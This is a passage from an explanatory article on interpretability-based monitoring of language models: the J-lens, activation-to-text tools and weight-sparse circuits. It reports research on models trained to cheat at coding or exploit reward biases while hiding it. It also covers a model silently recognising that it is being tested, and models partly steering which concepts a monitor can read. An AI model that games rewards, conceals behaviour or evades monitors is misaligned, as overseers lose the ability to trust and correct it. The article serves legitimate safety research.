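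### Two models trained to misbehave

The researchers also tested the lens on two models with known faults. One had learned to cheat while practising in real coding environments, after its developers trained it on documents about cheating in programming tasks. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chats but didn't fully remove the problem from its programming work.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests and forced each response to begin with "I". They read the middle-layer activations at that word and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the top ten. These words were common in the faulty model and almost absent from a comparison model. Neither model showed the signal on requests that didn't involve programming.

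The signal was substantial once the model had read the documents, before it had practiced cheating. At that stage, it might have reflected only an association between programming and fraud that the documents created, rather than a disposition to cheat. Practice strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which fits a disposition better. The signal was weaker when the researchers averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own responses, which is closer to what a monitor would read in normal use.

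The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that rate responses during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its responses, even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word in the bias-exploiting model.

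In both tests, the researchers knew what the developers had trained into the model and could choose words to match. An investigator without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" in a list of otherwise ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

The researchers also used the lens to test a way of improving behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. On tasks without interruption, its average dishonesty score in reports about invented bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in its J-space. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement on this test depended on them.

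### What the lens misses

Many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the observer has to connect them. Like the firing of concept cells, the list also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate.

The researchers partly solved the naming problem with a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words of any length. They computed each direction from the average activation just before the word would naturally appear. The lens could identify "blackmail" as a whole word. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of the steps leading to it, and it listed a few words for many texts where they were irrelevant.

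The lens finds no readable words in the first third of the layers, which is harder to interpret. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may represent such concepts in a form the lens can't read. Some lists from later layers make no sense either. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which finds intermediate steps more reliably. It sorts activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each, then combines the Jacobians into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts.

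Better readouts won't help with computation outside the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that, with practice, a harmful behaviour might become as automatic for a model as breaking lines at the right width, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

A model can also partly control which concepts appear. When a prompt described a concept as irrelevant to the task, the concept reached the top of the list less often than when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. The researchers didn't test whether a model could use this control to evade a monitor, but anyone relying on a J-space monitor would have to rule that out.

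Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects it to produce many false positives and miss some important things.

### Tools that write sentences about activations

Other tools describe an activation in sentences, which can show how concepts relate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of a short list of active features.

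This training doesn't directly reward the description for being true. Suppose the verbaliser mentions Paris whenever an activation is large along some direction unrelated to the city. The reconstructor could learn this association and rebuild the activation well, but a human reader would draw the wrong conclusion. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that every statement in the text is correct.

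Activation oracles, which date from December 2025, take an activation and a question as input and reply in words. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, so they can measure errors on similar questions held out of training. Measuring those errors doesn't establish how accurate an oracle is about a hidden motive, for which there may be no known answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that both kinds of tool can produce statements with no basis in the activation.

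The researchers also built an oracle lens that limits this risk. It proposes phrases, and a second model converts each phrase into a direction. They train this model beforehand and then freeze it, so it can't adapt to false descriptions. In the blackmail scenario, one phrase was "personal leverage over him", which is much more specific than "leverage". But on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that evens out the coordinates.

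| Tool | Output | Training | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Ranked tokens | None, only averaging | Noise, and concepts that no single token names |
| Oracle lens | Short phrases | Rebuilding activations from fixed directions | Much of the activation left unexplained |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free text | Two models learn together to rebuild activations | False statements that help with rebuilding |
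| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Questions with known answers | Plausible answers without a basis in the activation |

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this. The tool's text isn't enough to establish whether it is true, so they checked the audit's case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

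Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated some of these checks with the J-lens. They scored activations by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" stood out from 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. The score rose when they added a direction for recognising a test to the activations and fell when they subtracted it.

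The two methods agreed only partly on individual positions. Among about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, the natural language autoencoder marked 198 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. If that sample is typical, then on average about 15% of the unmarked positions, or nearly 14,000, score higher than a marked one. Neither method is ground truth, so either could be wrong where they disagree.

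In another comparison, AI investigators used either the J-lens or the autoencoder to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. Investigators with the J-lens did about as well as those with the autoencoder on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. But the correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder research, which gave the autoencoder an advantage.

### Use in production

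According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, methods that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The checks above make that caution understandable. Agreement between two imperfect tools can support a finding in an audit, where a researcher can run further tests. A production alarm also needs a known recall and false positive rate. Nobody can measure these without knowing which conversations contain the hidden reasoning.

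The alternative, reading the reasoning that models write out, may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

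## Networks trained so that single units carry single concepts

The monitors described so far read networks whose developers did nothing to make the units readable. A developer could instead train the network so that more concepts get their own unit. That would help a monitor only if the network still performs well and the remaining concepts don't move somewhere harder to read.

### Changing what neurons respond to

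Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need selective neurons. They added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between classes of image. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

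A neuron can be localist without being class-selective. A neuron that responds only to fur is localist for fur, but it responds to cats, dogs and bears alike, so a reward for class selectivity discourages it. The experiments therefore show that a network doesn't need neurons dedicated to its output classes, but they are weaker evidence about neurons dedicated to intermediate concepts.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to get more single-concept neurons in language models by replacing the usual nonlinear function with the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by that neuron's share of the layer's activity:

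output = xᵢ · e^xᵢ / Σⱼ e^xⱼ

The function favours features that have their own neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature gives them the inputs 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron outputs 1.42. A feature that gives all four neurons an input of 1 is equally strong, since both input vectors have length 2, but each neuron outputs only 0.25, so the output vector has length 0.5.

An Anthropic network design increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026). But the design also rescaled the layer's activations afterwards, which can restore a weak feature spread across many neurons to full strength. The Anthropic researchers suspected that the model kept many features in this form, where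 they were harder to find than in an ordinary network, so an observer could know less about the layer overall despite being able to interpret more of its neurons.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A newer method from OpenAI mainly restricts the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept a smaller share of the weights as training went on, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each step of a layer's computation to be nonzero.

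When a network has few connections, spreading a concept across several residual channels (coordinates of the residual stream) uses up more of them. If ten channels carried a concept together, every neuron that used the concept would need ten connections, instead of the one needed if the concept had its own channel. Individual channels can therefore have a meaning, which there is little reason to expect in an ordinary transformer.

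Sparse weights also make the computation easier to follow. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that even perfectly readable features must share a narrow residual stream, so large weights can appear to connect two features that never interact on real text. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the OpenAI project, weight sparsity's big advantage is that it rules out these interference weights.

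To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each unit had a trainable switch that either left it alone or froze it at its average activation on ordinary code. The search penalised both errors on the task and the number of unfrozen units.

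The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between its units. A sparse model and a dense model, whose weights are nearly all nonzero, predicted ordinary code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task.

### How one circuit closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. One published circuit selects the matching closing quote using nine connections.

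One residual channel marks an opening double quote and another marks an opening single quote. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads the double-quote channel and neuron 2790 reads the single-quote channel. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. The table gives simplified values for each unit.

| Unit | Opening double quote | Opening single quote | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 863 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
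| Neuron 2790 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 985 (the sum) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 460 (the difference) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The neurons are a pure pair, and the channels resemble the adding pair from the lying example. Each channel mixes the two neurons but is localist for a variable the model needs. Channel 985 shows whether a string opens at this token, and channel 460 shows which quote mark opens it.

An attention head in layer 10 then carries the information to the end of the string. The head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token, and that earlier token's weight grows exponentially with the product. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. In this circuit, the query is constant, the key comes from channel 985, and the value comes from channel 460.

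Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote gets a weight of e⁸, or about 2,981, and each of the other tokens gets 1. The opening quote therefore has 99.7% of the total weight, and the output is almost exactly 1 for a double quote or −1 for a single quote. The head writes this output to channel 83, which the model uses to predict the matching closing quote.

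Channel 83 would make a good monitor for its very simple concept. Across ordinary code, as well as in the task, it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clean example, and not all units are like this. The circuit's main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine.

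A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a detector for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did, even in the complete model. They report that such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Here the strength of the activation carries the information, so a monitor that checked only whether the channel was active couldn't distinguish one bracket from two.

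### How much of a sparse model is readable

The circuits cover only a few tasks, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual weights from the OpenAI model without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where the predictions changed. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and checking whether this undid the damage.

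| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the working weights are still unexplained. The reported percentages of weights explained are probably too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

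A neuron's label can also be incomplete. One neuron in the sparse story model seemed to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights responded to those verbs, but others lowered its activity for "thought" and "believed", and several responded to punctuation.

### What sparse weights cost

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists this as a challenge.

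Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, in large part because computer chips multiply dense blocks of numbers much faster than they do other work. On an H100, a common AI chip, the circuits for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero, so a program that uses the fast circuits spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero, and skipping the zeros means using the slower ones.

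Better training methods could reduce the computing power that sparse models need, since many neurons currently end up doing nothing. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, and so are unlikely ever to reach the abilities of frontier models. Removing weights from a trained network may not be a good alternative to training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that this made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but not its computation.

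### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with maps called bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP step. Training rewards accurate translation. It also uses hybrids, in which one model computes the first few steps, a bridge translates the result and the other model finishes. The hybrid's predictions have to match the dense model's, which makes the sparse model less likely to reach the same answers in a completely different way.

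The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from its double-quote value to its single-quote value. If these values are 2 and −2, the change is −4, and the bridge converts it into −4 times the corresponding direction in the dense model. Adding the result to the dense model's activations sharply raised the probability of a closing single quote. A second test used a channel for whether a line began with a word such as "while", and the effect was weaker.

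These edits show that the dense model uses the directions the bridge found, but the model may also represent the same information in other ways. The half of a bridge that reads the dense model works like a sparse autoencoder, so it could miss features in the same way.

Explaining everything a frontier model does would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves something important, such as deception or refusal. This would be much closer to a usable monitor. However, its developers would again have to choose the examples, and deception probes have often failed on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data.

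### Circuits that are readable but wrong

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (February 2026) repeated the OpenAI work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The models had three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, and deciding whether a sentence ended in a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by less.

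The circuits looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they didn't reflect what the complete model was doing:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.
- In one circuit, an attention head gave every token equal weight. In the complete model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
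- Some units changed their meaning. One unit signalled questions in the pruned circuit, but in the complete model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.
- Many circuits generalised differently from the model. In the task with two people, the search used only sentences about a man and a woman, so "the opposite of the second person's gender" always gave the right answer. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong.

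Pruning can create a behaviour that the complete model doesn't have. Suppose one unit raises the score of "when" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. They cancel in the complete model, but a search that keeps the first and removes the second produces a circuit that favours "when". A commenter on Drori's post describes this problem and suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which removed units to switch back on. Here the adversary would restore the second unit, and the circuit would fail the test.

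The commenter suspects that recent studies of neurons have the same problem. The circuit of 200 neurons that chooses a verb in Llama is probably less vulnerable to it, because Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effects rather than searching for the best-performing combination.

Drori set the removed units to zero, unlike OpenAI, which set them to their average activation, because zero usually gave smaller circuits. Another commenter had generally found the opposite and was surprised, but called the evidence that units change their behaviour "very crisp". Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 units.

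The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. It weakens the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure depends entirely on pruning. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method. The evidence for the quote and bracket circuits is stronger, since channel 83 kept its meaning in the complete model and the bracket circuit correctly predicted a mistake that the complete model makes. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

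### What a monitor would gain and still have to prove

Suppose a sparse model had a channel for "the statement I am making is false" that was as clean as channel 83. A developer could set an alarm on it without collecting labelled lies to train a probe. The developer could trace its few connections backwards to look for harmless inputs that activate it, such as fiction. They could also trace them forwards to see whether the channel affects what the model says, which a successful probe doesn't show.

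Nobody has reported such a channel. The published circuits concern code and simple sentences. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things. They think a small amount of superposition may always be useful to a model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

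Even with a clean channel, the developer would have to show that the model can't lie without using it. If half of the model's lies involved the channel and the other half involved only unexplained units, an alarm on the channel would have a recall of 50%. Tests that happened to include only lies that involved the channel would show a recall of 100%. Pruning wouldn't reveal the missed lies, because it covers only the behaviour in the chosen examples.

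A developer could look for the missing half by freezing the channel and checking whether the model still lies, or by training a probe on all the other units. If the model still lies with the channel frozen, something relevant is outside it. A successful probe would be a warning too, although the model might not use the information the probe found. Finding nothing in both tests is weaker evidence, because the model might lie differently in situations the developer didn't test. A linear probe would also miss information that exists only in the combination of several units, as with the neurons p₂ and d in the lying example.
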